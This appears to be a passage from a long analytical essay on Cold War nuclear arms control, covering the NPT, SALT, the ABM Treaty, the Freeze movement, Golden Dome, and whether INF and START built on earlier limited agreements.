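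The superpowers preferred the narrower treaty, the NPT, which classed a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it had tested a bomb before January 1967. Five countries qualified. In his December 1970 lecture *El Continente Americano dentro de la Problemática Mundial*, João Augusto de Araújo Castro, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, said the superpowers were trying to freeze world power at two arbitrary dates. These were the NPT's cut-off and 24 October 1945, when the UN Charter came into force and gave five countries permanent seats on the Security Council. He complained that the NPT treated strong countries as adult and responsible and weak ones as neither. He expected SALT to remove only the "over-overkill", so that the superpowers would still have overkill.

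Castro also joked about how the superpowers' improving relations had affected countries like his. Eight countries outside the two blocs had joined the Geneva disarmament talks in 1962 to mediate between East and West, but he said the American and Soviet co-chairmen then got on so well that they began to disarm the mediators.

Castro supported general disarmament, but much of his complaint was about rank, and a country can also raise its rank by building a bomb. Brazil and India had both refused to join the NPT. In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device and declared that it would not accept a rule reserving "peaceful" nuclear explosions for five states. In *The Road to Prohibition*, a history of disarmament diplomacy, Kjølv Egeland (2017) argues that India's wish to be recognized as a major power was an important reason for the test.

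### SALT before the General Assembly

On the day the NPT opened for signature in 1968, Lyndon Johnson announced the talks that became SALT. The preambles of both 1972 SALT agreements mention Article VI of the NPT, which requires parties to negotiate about disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union were presenting SALT as their side of the NPT bargain.

At first many other governments accepted this. Yugoslavia's delegation called the SALT talks an "encouraging sign of progress", and even India applauded. But by October 1970 Tanzania's delegation wondered whether arms control was "a mere charade". After the signing, the Saudi delegation said SALT had only "put salt on wounds". The Irish, who had started the process that led to the NPT, warned that the continuing arms race was making the promise to disarm less credible.

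Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist and peace researcher, wrote in 1972 that SALT was "probably the most significant armament agreement in world history". This overstates SALT's role in causing the build-up, since both superpowers had started their MIRV programmes before they signed. It is more accurate as a description of the bargain, in which two governments formally agreed that each could keep a huge force and go on improving it.

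Many governments also objected to being excluded from the talks. In 1972 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of countries outside the two Cold War blocs, declared that the fate of the world should not rest with "a small syndicate of states". According to Egeland, Araujo Castro (1972), in *The United Nations and the Freezing of the International Power Structure*, accused the superpowers of trying to form a directorate to run an unequal world. Time's *Prizes* reports that Myrdal later called the Geneva negotiations "a kind of occupational therapy" for everyone but the superpowers. Most countries wanted a complete test ban, but the superpowers kept raising lesser matters, such as nuclear weapons on the seabed.

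The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is the clearest example of the legitimation critics described. It banned only underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Thailand's delegation complained that the treaty "appears to legitimize the very underground tests we want to suspend". A threshold, like a ceiling on missiles, does imply that anything below it is acceptable.

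The first conference to review the NPT met in Geneva in May 1975. The Soviet delegation claimed "appreciable progress" on disarmament, while others pointed out that there were more nuclear weapons than in 1968. Mexico and its allies proposed that the nuclear powers suspend underground testing for ten years once 100 countries had joined the NPT (91 had so far), and for three more years with every five further members. The superpowers refused and said that nuclear disarmament was a matter for the two of them. The United States tested a 380-kiloton bomb underground in Nevada during the conference.

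### Disappointment or legitimation?

The non-aligned diplomats' protests fit poorly with the claim that agreements made arsenals look legitimate. An arsenal gains legitimacy when people who objected to it stop objecting, or begin to defend it, even though it has become no smaller or safer. These diplomats became more critical after SALT I. They may have feared that the agreement would make the arsenals acceptable to others, but it clearly hadn't persuaded them.

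Better evidence comes from 1978, when the non-aligned countries obtained a special session of the General Assembly on disarmament. The session's final document recognized every state's right to take part "on an equal footing" in disarmament negotiations that directly affected its security. Egeland concludes that this restored the legitimacy of the whole system for a while, although both arsenals were still growing. Many of the same countries that had scorned SALT I then welcomed SALT II. *A History of Nuclear Haves and Have-Nots*, Egel's (2025) review of Egeland's later book, quotes Egeland's explanation that the "social environment" of nuclear diplomacy had changed, not the contents of SALT. Egeland slightly overstates this, because SALT II did limit MIRVs and would have required some Soviet cuts. Still, approval rose along with the number of warheads, as the claim about legitimation predicts.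 The approval probably owed more to the promise of a role in negotiations than to anything in SALT.

Egeland sees the same cycle in 1975–78, 1991–99 and 2013–17. Countries without nuclear weapons lose patience, and new institutions and promises follow. In the first two rounds, these calmed the anger for a time. But the nuclear powers had to promise more each time, and since they were never going to keep these promises, the next round of anger was worse. Egel points out that linking disarmament so closely to recognition may lead governments to undervalue real progress that the superpowers make without them, even though the warheads are dismantled either way.

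Because the promises were in a treaty, critics could also accuse the superpowers of breaking them. By Egeland's count, the records of the 1975 conference mention Article VI 164 times and security assurances or guarantees, meaning promises to protect non-nuclear countries from nuclear attack, only 46 times. A promise that makes an arsenal more acceptable can therefore make it less acceptable once people stop believing the promise. In 1975, though, the accusations had little practical force because the superpowers could reject every proposal and suffer only some embarrassment.

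### Abolition as a distant ideal

It is puzzling that the arrangement has lasted half a century if so few diplomats believed the promise to disarm. *The Ideology of Nuclear Order* (Egeland, 2021) attributes its survival to assumptions shared by officials and experts in the nuclear-armed states and most of their allies. They agree that the world should eventually abolish nuclear weapons. Until then, they consider deterrence necessary, trust the established powers with it, and worry mainly about other countries getting the bomb. They favour modest, practical steps and think anything bolder would be dangerous.

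Egeland's main example is a series of newspaper articles that Henry Kissinger and three other retired American policymakers published between 2007 and 2013. The four compared a world without nuclear weapons to the top of a very tall mountain that nobody could yet see, and they also called for investment in a modernized nuclear weapons infrastructure. Many readers welcomed the articles as a revival of disarmament. Egeland thinks they illustrate how the distant goal of disarmament justifies present arsenals, since a government can keep its weapons as long as it is still working toward that goal.

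His best evidence is that since the 1960s or earlier, advocates have recommended steps such as a complete test ban, an end to the production of fissile material for weapons, and promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and none of these is fully in place. Myrdal's proposals of 1967 included the first two.

Egeland also looked at which nuclear dangers newspapers cover. Between 2017 and 2019 the *New York Times* published 728 articles containing the phrase "nuclear weapon" or "nuclear weapons". About two-thirds concerned Iran or North Korea, and only 30 mentioned the modernization programmes or arms racing of the established powers. This fits his argument, but North Korea was testing bombs and missiles in 2017, so editors had an ordinary reason to write about it.

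It is harder to show that these assumptions keep the arsenals in place. A government that wants nuclear weapons for its security would leave the steps unfinished whatever its experts believed. Egeland also allows that people may go along with the system out of cynicism, because resistance seems pointless. Because his theory fits both belief and disbelief, it is about as hard to refute as Mutimer's. He acknowledges that the world has far fewer warheads than in 1986, but stresses that enough remain for a catastrophe.

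Much of his argument replies to William Walker, a scholar of international relations who defends the nuclear order. Walker describes it as two managed systems, one of deterrence for states with nuclear weapons and one of abstinence for the rest. In the traditional view he set out in 2000, the five recognized powers held their weapons as "a temporary trust". He thought no other effective and legitimate order was possible, and that the only alternative was "a highly conflictual and destructive disorder".

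In Walker's defense, if countries without the bomb had seen the arrangement as nothing but domination, more of them might have built one, and there might now be many more than nine nuclear-armed states. Preventing that could justify what the critics call legitimation. Egeland answers that experts have predicted the collapse of the NPT for decades, that support for it has never been higher, and that most countries never tried to get nuclear weapons. If most countries didn't want the bomb anyway, the promise to disarm was not what held them back. The two therefore disagree partly about how many countries would have built bombs under a different order, which nobody can observe. A separate problem with Walker's idea of a temporary trust is that the NPT sets no date for the trust to end and names nobody who can end it.

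### The ban treaty of 2017

On 7 July 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans developing, possessing or using them. All nine nuclear-armed states and most of their allies had boycotted the negotiations.

Most opponents of the treaty said that they shared its goal and disputed only its method. Australia recommended a "practical" approach, and France called the step-by-step approach "the only realistic" one. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, said that her country would love a ban but could not protect its people if "bad actors" kept their weapons. Japan's foreign minister objected that the treaty differed from his country's approach, which aimed at "a world free of nuclear weapons".

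An American official called the treaty "pie in the sky" because it would not bind the nuclear-armed states. This is a strong objection if the aim was to dismantle warheads soon, but many supporters mainly wanted to remove the status that the NPT had given five countries, by writing a rule with no exception for them. Egeland suggests that this might break the cycle he describes, because the countries without nuclear weapons were no longer waiting for the nuclear powers to recognize them as equals.

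The vote counts against the strongest version of the claim that agreements made arsenals look legitimate. After almost fifty years of the NPT and the agreements that followed it, nearly two-thirds of the UN's members wanted to outlaw nuclear weapons. The governments that defended the existing order mostly had nuclear weapons or relied on an ally's, so they had reasons to accept it that had little to do with arms control agreements. Sweden, Myrdal's own country, never joined the ban treaty, and it joined NATO in 2024. Fear of Russia seems to have done more than SALT to make nuclear weapons acceptable to Swedes.

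### Protest after the 1963 test ban

The claim about public pressure mainly concerns Western voters, and its standard example is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. In the years before the treaty, marches to or from Aldermaston, the British nuclear weapons laboratory, drew up to 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine. The movement dwindled from the mid-1960s. In Gallup polls reprinted in the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud*, the share of Americans who named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent in 1964.

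Testing continued underground. The United States carried out about 1,030 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and the Soviet Union about 715 between 1949 and 1990, with roughly two-thirds of each total coming after 1963. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer considered whether the public had relaxed because the danger really had diminished. He called this "the most reassuring answer" and then contrasted the treaties with the weapons themselves, in a passage quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *When the Left Turned Its Back on Nuclear Disarmament*.

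The timing fits the claim only loosely. The two polls were taken five years apart, and the Cuban missile crisis occurred and ended peacefully in between, so some of the drop may have come before the treaty. The marches also did not stop at once. In 1964, the year after the signing, about half a million people marched in twenty countries, compared with some 200,000 in the spring of 1962.

Many of the protesters had also worried about radioactive fallout, which the treaty greatly reduced. Parents who had marched because of radioactive strontium in milk therefore had good reason to stop. The claim that the treaty weakened public pressure applies better to people who had opposed the weapons themselves. The treaty removed the most visible sign of the arms race, the mushroom cloud, but the race continued.

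*The Power of Protest* argues that governments accepted arms control, including both SALT agreements, because of mass protest. Combined with the critics' claim, this would mean that protest produces a treaty, the treaty calms the protest, and nobody is left to push for the next step. That is a reasonable account of 1963, but it doesn't fit SALT I. Protest against nuclear weapons was weak when the superpowers signed that agreement in 1972, so they probably had other reasons for signing, and there was little protest for the agreement to calm.

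### The Nuclear Freeze

Randall Forsberg, an American, began as a typist at the Stockholm peace research institute that Myrdal had persuaded the Swedish government to fund. There she learned that talks on a complete test ban had broken down because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow only three. According to Macmillan, which published a book that tells the story, she wondered why they had not compromised on five.

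In 1980 Randall Forsberg wrote the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which urged the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. The proposal avoided two of SALT's faults: it set no high ceiling for either side to build up to, and it covered warheads as well as launchers, which left much less room to shift effort into unrestricted weapons. Stability theorists could object that it would also stop either side from replacing vulnerable missiles with safer ones. Ronald Reagan objected that it would preserve a Soviet advantage.

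In her Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *Disarmament, Technology and the Growth in Violence*, Myrdal (1982) supported a freeze as a first step in "a realistic disarmament policy" and complained that preparations for war had acquired "a kind of legitimacy". She therefore accepted partial measures, provided that they stopped the race, and PRIO's *Alva Myrdal, Research, and Nuclear Disarmament* notes that she preferred achievable goals to broad slogans. Kruzel's portrait of her as a true believer who saw no dilemmas is somewhat unfair.

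The freeze campaign grew quickly after the Senate shelved SALT II. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes. That November, voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot. The House passed an amended resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149, but the Senate rejected a freeze in October, and the superpowers never adopted one.

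One would expect this revival if the critics were right, because the public had lost the reassurance of a working agreement. But Peace Magazine dates the revival to the late 1970s, when the SALT II talks were still going on, and lists other causes, including fear of nuclear power plants, the end of the Vietnam War and the return of the Cold War. The invasion of Afghanistan both ended SALT II's chances of ratification and frightened people, so its effects are hard to separate from those of losing the treaty.

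The Freeze probably pushed Reagan towards negotiation, since he opened new talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, the same month as the large Central Park rally. It did much less to stop the weapons. Three weeks after the House passed its freeze resolution, it voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX missile. Judging by the vote totals, about 80 or more members must have voted for both, and their support for the freeze presumably made it easier to explain their missile vote to constituents.

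## The ABM Treaty as a race that was prevented

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited a competition that was still at an early stage, whereas the Freeze campaigners were trying to stop an arms race that had been running for decades. When Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty in 1972, neither country had much of a missile defence, and neither built a nationwide one in the thirty years it lasted. If the treaty was the reason they didn't, it is the strongest counterexample to the critique.

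### How a defence can lead to more missiles

Suppose again that two countries have 1,000 missiles each, with one warhead per missile, and that a surprise attack leaves the victim with 200. Now suppose that the attacker also has 200 interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of stopping one warhead. If the victim fires its remaining missiles, the interceptors stop 160 warheads and only 40 get through. The victim could prepare for this by building more missiles or by adding warheads to the ones it has:

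| Victim's force before the attack | Attacker's interceptors | Warheads left after the attack | Warheads stopped | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 missiles, one warhead each | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 1,000 missiles, one warhead each | 200 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 1,800 missiles, one warhead each | 200 | 360 | 160 | 200 |
| 1,000 missiles, two warheads each | 200 | 400 | 160 | 240 |

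In the third row, the attacker has also grown to 1,800 missiles, so it can still aim one at every silo. Its attack destroys four out of five of the victim's new missiles, so the victim needs 800 new missiles to offset 200 interceptors. Adding a second warhead to each old missile would be cheaper, but would also make a first strike more tempting.

The same interceptors would stop only 160 of the 1,000 warheads in an all-out first strike, or 16 percent, compared with 80 percent of the retaliation. Missile defence therefore helps a country most when it has struck first, which is why stability theorists disliked it.

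The example assumes that everyone knows how well the interceptors work. A cautious planner who faces 200 untested interceptors may assume that all of them will hit and that more are coming. A defence that barely works can therefore provoke nearly as large a build-up as a good one. The United States reacted this way when it developed MIRVs, partly to overwhelm a large defence that the Soviet Union never built.

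In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, Robert McNamara argued that an American anti-missile system would force the Soviet Union to add offensive weapons, and that a Soviet attack would then do about as much damage as before. He estimated that if the United States built a $10 billion system, the Soviets did nothing, and the United States then struck first, about 70 million Soviet citizens and 15 million Americans would die. He expected that the Soviets would instead add weapons until they could again kill about 80 million Americans, and that the United States would then have to enlarge its system.

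McNamara made the argument publicly in a September 1967 speech, summarized in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). In the same speech he announced a "thin" ABM system, directed mainly at China. Some people saw the system as a bargaining chip, including a RAND expert quoted in Time's *The Missing Card*, who thought the United States had lacked one until then. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, hoped the system would lead to talks and spare each superpower a $40 billion race.

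### What the treaty allowed

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory or laying the groundwork for doing so. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A site could have a radius of up to 150 kilometres and hold up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. A protocol signed in July 1974 reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept one around a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota.

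The negotiators also tried to block ways around these numbers. They banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. They banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload quickly. Neither side could give other missiles, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to stop long-range ones, or supply ABM systems to its allies. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, because a large radar in the interior could help to guide interceptors. (The Soviet Union broke this last rule with a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, as it admitted in 1989.)

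The Interim Agreement, signed on the same day, did not limit the number of warheads per missile. The two governments knew how to write a rule against multiplying weapons on a single launcher, because they had written one for defence.

Each side could continue testing at agreed ranges with up to 15 launchers. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its "supreme interests" at risk.

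### How rivals in Washington came to back one text

Johnson wanted a treaty because he was already paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes, and he feared that conservatives would punish him if he limited American defences on his own. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Soviet leaders turned him down at first and didn't agree to talks until he was about to leave office.

Nixon had promised conservative voters he would restore American superiority. In March 1969 his Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, a system with 12 main sites that would give limited protection to cities and nuclear forces. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American strengths in computing, electronics and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a much better system than the Soviets could build. They wanted any agreement to permit all 12 sites. William Rogers, the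 Secretary of State, and Gerard Smith, the head of the arms control agency, wanted to stop building and ban ABM systems altogether.

Congress broke the deadlock almost by accident in August 1969, when the Senate split 50-50 on funding the first phase of Safeguard and Vice President Spiro Agnew had to cast the deciding vote. Laird and Packard concluded that they would not get 12 sites any time soon, so they began to favour a strict treaty, which would hold the Soviet Union to the two sites Congress had authorized for the United States. Rogers and Smith could support the same limit because they thought missile defences were dangerous whichever side had them. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites each, and the Soviets accepted the principle immediately.

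Laird and Packard soon regretted the offer. In the summer of 1970 the Senate seemed willing to pay for more sites if they defended missile silos, and in 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American sites for each Soviet one. American negotiators reduced the ratio to two to one. The department then suggested placing thousands of short-range interceptors next to American silos while the Soviets kept only their system around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equality.

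Laird's side still kept a working site to learn from and the right to test, and American laboratories could research new kinds of defence as long as they stopped short of testing them. A complete ban would have been easier to verify, because any test would have been a violation, but Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep their own options open. Officials on their side also insisted on the withdrawal clause, which the Soviet delegation and the Americans who favoured stability considered unnecessary.

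Rogers and Smith wanted a permanent limit on a weapon they expected would always be dangerous, while Laird and Packard wanted to delay the Soviets until American technology had improved and Congress was more receptive.

### Whether there would have been a race

Judged by what it limited when it was signed, the ABM Treaty looks almost as shallow as the rest of SALT. Its limit of two sites per country was far below Laird's 12, but it matched what Congress had already agreed to fund. In 1974 the two governments lowered the limit to one, and each kept the site it already had. If the treaty prevented a race, it must have done so by ruling out defenses they would have built later. There are three other explanations for why they didn't build them.

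One explanation for the absence of a race, other than the treaty, is that the defences did not work well. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, American officials judged the Soviet system too weak to threaten their ability to retaliate, and widely agreed that no American system could fully stop an all-out Soviet attack. Yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an American system because they thought saving some lives and missiles would justify the cost. Poor technology probably explains why nobody built a complete shield, but it would not have kept governments from building partial ones or adding warheads to defeat them.

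Congress is a better explanation, at least on the American side. Its resistance had already persuaded Laird to give up on 12 sites, and in 1975 the House voted to close the Grand Forks site just as it became fully operational, although the treaty allowed it to stay. Congress might have stopped Safeguard without a treaty, but senators were prepared to consider more sites in 1970, and they had no control over what the Soviet Union built. If Soviet defences had spread beyond Moscow, many senators would have found it hard to keep voting no. The treaty also made it easier to close Grand Forks, because Congress could be fairly confident that the Soviets would stay at one site.

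The remaining explanation is that offence was cheaper than defence. Pentagon estimates in the 1960s at first put the cost of an American defence at two to ten times what the Soviets would have to spend to overcome it, though a later estimate put the two costs about equal. A government that believed the first figure should not have needed a treaty to keep it from building a defence. But McNamara believed that the Soviets could cancel out a large defence, and he still announced a small one. Cheap offence also makes the feared race more likely in one respect, because the rival can easily afford to respond.

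Together, these explanations make a race between two nationwide defences in the 1970s look unlikely. A smaller competition seems more likely than not, perhaps with three or four American sites, several Soviet ones, and extra warheads on both sides as a precaution. The main uncertainty is about the Soviet Union, whose quick acceptance of low limits in 1970 could mean that it feared American technology or that it had no major plans of its own to give up.

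In its last years, the treaty clearly stopped the United States from building defences it wanted. The evidence that it did so earlier is much weaker. In the 1980s the Reagan administration argued that the text allowed tests of some advanced defences, but those defences were not ready to test or deploy. By the late 1990s many American officials thought the technology was ready, and they worried about small missile arsenals in countries such as North Korea. Bill Clinton tried to amend the treaty to permit new deployments, but Russia refused. George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, construction of a missile defence site in Alaska, which the treaty had prohibited, began a few days later.

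### Why warheads multiplied anyway

The treaty's preamble stated that limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons. If McNamara was right that each side built up its forces in reaction to the other, offensive forces should have levelled off once the threat of large defences was gone. Instead, the number of warheads kept growing as both sides deployed MIRVs.

The MIRV programmes continued after the ABM Treaty partly because both sides had begun them before it was signed. But the United States could have stopped in 1972, when the treaty removed the need to overwhelm a Soviet missile defence. It continued because MIRVs also covered more targets cheaply and gave it a lead over the Soviet Union.

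This counts against McNamara's theory, which attributed too much of the offensive race to reactions to defence, but it counts less against the case for the treaty. Both countries added thousands of warheads when almost all of them were likely to get through, so they would hardly have added fewer if they had faced several hundred interceptors. Disarmament advocates who came to support the treaty in the 1980s argued similarly that deep cuts in missiles would be possible only if neither side had to worry about the other's defences. The two countries signed START in 1991 with the ABM Treaty still in force, which fits their argument but doesn't prove it, since the Cold War was also ending.

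The MIRV programmes began before the treaty, which also counts against the possible criticism that the treaty redirected the arms race towards offensive weapons by restricting only missile defences.

### What followed the American withdrawal

The United States built a modest number of missile defences after 2002. By the end of 2017 it had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than half of the 100 that the treaty would have allowed at its single site. Unlike the defences the treaty allowed, these were meant to protect the whole country, and there was no longer any limit on adding more. The United States also put interceptors on ships and in Romania, and began work on a site in Poland.

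No race in weapon numbers followed, at least at first. In February 2018, Russia and the United States both declared they were within New START's limits.

A few weeks later, on 1 March 2018, Vladimir Putin presented a set of new weapons. Julian Cooper, in *Russia's Invincible Weapons*, lists them:

- Sarmat, a heavy ICBM
- a cruise missile with a nuclear engine
- a nuclear-powered undersea drone
- Kinzhal, a hypersonic missile launched from an aircraft
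- Avangard, a glide vehicle carried by an ICBM
- a laser weapon of unstated purpose

In the speech annotated in RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, Putin said Russia was building its new strategic weapons in response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and the missile defences that followed. He complained that New START was losing its value because Russia was reducing its missiles while the United States added interceptors without limit. If Russia did nothing, he said, its nuclear forces would eventually become worthless.

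Putin's explanation fits some of these weapons better than others. The cruise missile and the undersea drone are slow and complicated ways to deliver a warhead, and they make most sense for a country that fears its ordinary missiles will not get through. Sarmat can approach over the South Pole, away from American defences, but Russia also needed it to replace an ageing Soviet missile. Kinzhal, with a range of a little over 2,000 kilometres, has many uses unrelated to defences in Alaska. Putin was also running for re-election that month, which made it convenient to blame Washington.

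Forty-four interceptors could have stopped at most a small part of Russia's force, and Putin boasted in the same speech that all Russian ICBMs already carried inexpensive means of getting past defences. He said he was worried about how large the American system might become. The same worst-case planning had helped to produce MIRVs, and without a treaty he had no limit to plan around. Part of Russia's response also went into weapons that the remaining agreements did not count. Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* judged at the time that New START would cover Sarmat, but that four of the other nuclear-armed systems fell outside both New START and the INF Treaty.

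### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered plans for a defence against missile attacks of every kind, including Russian and Chinese ones. The programme, now called Golden Dome, includes interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty had banned.

Golden Dome's first aim has since become narrower. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that in September General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described two stages. The first, due by 2028, would mostly connect existing systems to protect against attacks by smaller states and surprise attacks on the American leadership. The second, due by 2035, would add newer technologies. The full constellation of space interceptors does not exist yet. Twelve companies have passed ground tests, and flight tests should begin in 2027.

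Congress has provided nearly $25 billion, and in November the programme's deputy director said that all of its funding was already committed, according to *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (DefenseScoop, 2026). Future funding is less certain. The Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion for 2027 through a special budget bill and only $398 million through the ordinary budget. Senate appropriators objected to this arrangement, proposed adding $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget instead, and asked for an independent cost estimate. Guetlein had warned in August that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made its funding a priority, according to *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026). Unlike the senators who nearly blocked Safeguard in 1969, these appropriators support the programme and are arguing about how to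 pay for it.

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated about $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would broadly meet Trump's order. The Pentagon had not released its design, so the two figures may be for very different systems.

CBO's calculation also gives a modern version of the cost problem that McNamara faced. According to CBO's reasoning, quoted by the defence news site TWZ (2026), an interceptor in space has only three to five minutes to reach a missile while its engines are still burning, so it must be close by at launch. But satellites in low orbit keep moving, and most are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. CBO found that it would take 7,800 interceptors to be sure of engaging just ten missiles launched together, and that each would need replacing about every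 five years.

That is 780 satellites for each missile. If costs rose in proportion, at CBO's average of $22 million per satellite, the United States would have to spend about $17 billion to counter each missile an enemy added to its salvo. It would also have to replace those satellites every five years. Ground-based interceptors are much cheaper, so this ratio does not apply to Golden Dome as a whole.

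CBO expected that Russia or China could overwhelm its hypothetical system with their existing forces, but might still add missiles to be sure. Nobody can yet say whether Golden Dome will lead them to add missiles, because it is only partly designed and both countries also have other reasons to build.

### What made an early limit possible

In 1972 neither side had to give up much that it already had. The Soviet Union could keep its system around Moscow, and the United States had not finished any of its sites. With MIRVs, by contrast, a ban would have meant halting American deployment while the Soviets had not yet tested theirs. (Proposals to limit AI training before a dangerous model exists rely on the same advantage of timing.)

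Acting early was not enough by itself. American officials had passed up an early chance to stop MIRVs because they expected to benefit from being ahead. Laird and Packard also thought the United States was ahead in missile defence, but they could not rely on exploiting that lead while Congress refused to pay for it. The leading side may need to doubt that it can use its advantage before it will agree to stop.

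The treaty also covered nearly all missile defences. It defined an ABM system as one meant to stop long-range missiles in flight, restricted where interceptors could be based, and barred giving other missiles the same ability. The Washington Naval Treaty, by contrast, had capped battleships but left navies free to build big cruisers. A nationwide defence also needed large radars, which took years to build and were visible to satellites, so neither side had to fear that the other would suddenly deploy one.

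It is hard to tell from a single treaty which of these conditions were essential. The domestic bargain probably was, since Nixon needed the support of both the officials who wanted a permanent limit and those who wanted a temporary one. He won over the second group by allowing research, a working site and a right to withdraw. Thirty years later, a US government that thought its technology was ready withdrew from the treaty.

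## The defence of step-by-step limits

Most defenders of the Interim Agreement, the other half of SALT I, argue that it led to better agreements rather than that it prevented a race. This view is a form of incrementalism, which holds that modest, partial agreements are worth having and make deeper ones more likely. The defenders concede that both arsenals kept growing under SALT, but argue that a decade of talks gave the two governments common definitions, accepted ways to monitor each other, a standing body for complaints and experienced negotiators. In their view, this groundwork made the cuts of the INF Treaty and START possible.

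### How much INF and START cut

Under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, by the Federation of American Scientists' count. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, and the American total included 443 ground-launched cruise missiles. By June 1994 the Americans had carried out 749 inspections at former Soviet sites, and the Soviets and Russians had carried out 554 at American sites. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* describes the treaty as the first nuclear agreement to reduce arms instead of setting ceilings. But the treaty applied to missiles and launchers, and each side could remove and keep the nuclear warheads.

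START allowed each side 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 of those on ballistic missiles. The 40 percent cut in warheads is based on the treaty's counting rules. Bunn (1990), in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, written a year before the signing, estimated the real cut in long-range forces at 10 to 20 percent. The figures differ partly because the treaty counted a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead, however many bombs it carried. Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, quotes a Congressional Budget Office report that concluded START would only return both arsenals to their levels of 1982, when the talks began. Bunn expected a deeper cut where stability theorists most wanted one, with the number of warheads on Soviet missiles falling by half.

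### What the later treaties took from SALT

| | SALT | INF (1987) | START (1991) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main things counted | Launchers | Missiles and launchers | Missiles, bombers and warheads |
| Level of the limits | Mostly near or above existing forces | Zero | Below existing forces |
| Monitoring | Satellites and other national means | The same, plus inspectors | The same, plus inspectors |
| Data each side declared | Totals by category, from 1979 | Numbers and locations | Numbers, locations and technical details |
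| Joint body for disputes | Standing Consultative Commission | Special Verification Commission | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission |

Satellites can't see inside a missile, so SALT II relied on flight tests. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. START counted a fixed number of warheads for each missile of a given type.

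The limits on the largest Soviet missiles show how one agreement built on another. SALT I froze the missiles' launchers at 308, and SALT II kept that number. START cut it to 154, which at ten warheads each meant 1,540 warheads instead of 3,080. During the SALT years, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a small community of experts on both sides worked out the terms, definitions and counting rules that the later treaties relied on.

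Monitoring also developed in stages. In 1972 each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its missiles from them, and the 1979 and 1987 treaties kept that rule. The 1972 Interim Agreement didn't state how many land-based missiles either side had. In 1979 the Soviet Union declared totals for each category, and in 1987 it listed where its INF missiles were.

Many of the people who negotiated SALT also worked on the later INF and START talks. Paul Nitze served on the SALT I delegation and led the first American team at the INF talks. Edward Rowny, the general whom Henry Jackson had picked for SALT II, led the first American START team. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Karpov, had led the Soviet delegation at the end of SALT II. Nitze and Rowny had both opposed SALT II despite having worked on the SALT talks. In *A Call to Arms Control*, Williams (2022) reviews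 a history by Michael Krepon, who argues that George H. W. Bush's administration could conclude so many agreements because it had two decades of experience to build on.

The evidence for the standing channel is weaker. The Standing Consultative Commission dealt smoothly with 41 obsolete launchers in 1976, but not with the illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk. The Americans discovered the radar in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989, under Gorbachev. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, argues in a 2021 paper for CSBA, a Washington think tank, that the Soviet Union had to clean up its compliance record before the big agreements were possible. If he is right, those agreements depended on something the commission could not achieve by itself.

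On-site inspections were the sharpest break with SALT. Soviet governments had long resisted them, and that resistance had helped to block the proposed ban on MIRVs. Gorbachev's government accepted inspections of military exercises in the Stockholm agreement of September 1986, a set of European confidence-building measures. Lodgaard (2020), in *Arms Control and World Order*, calls such measures stepping stones to the disarmament treaties. In Lodgaard's account, Gorbachev's thaw made the Stockholm agreement possible, and the agreement then improved relations further.

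### Gorbachev as the rival explanation

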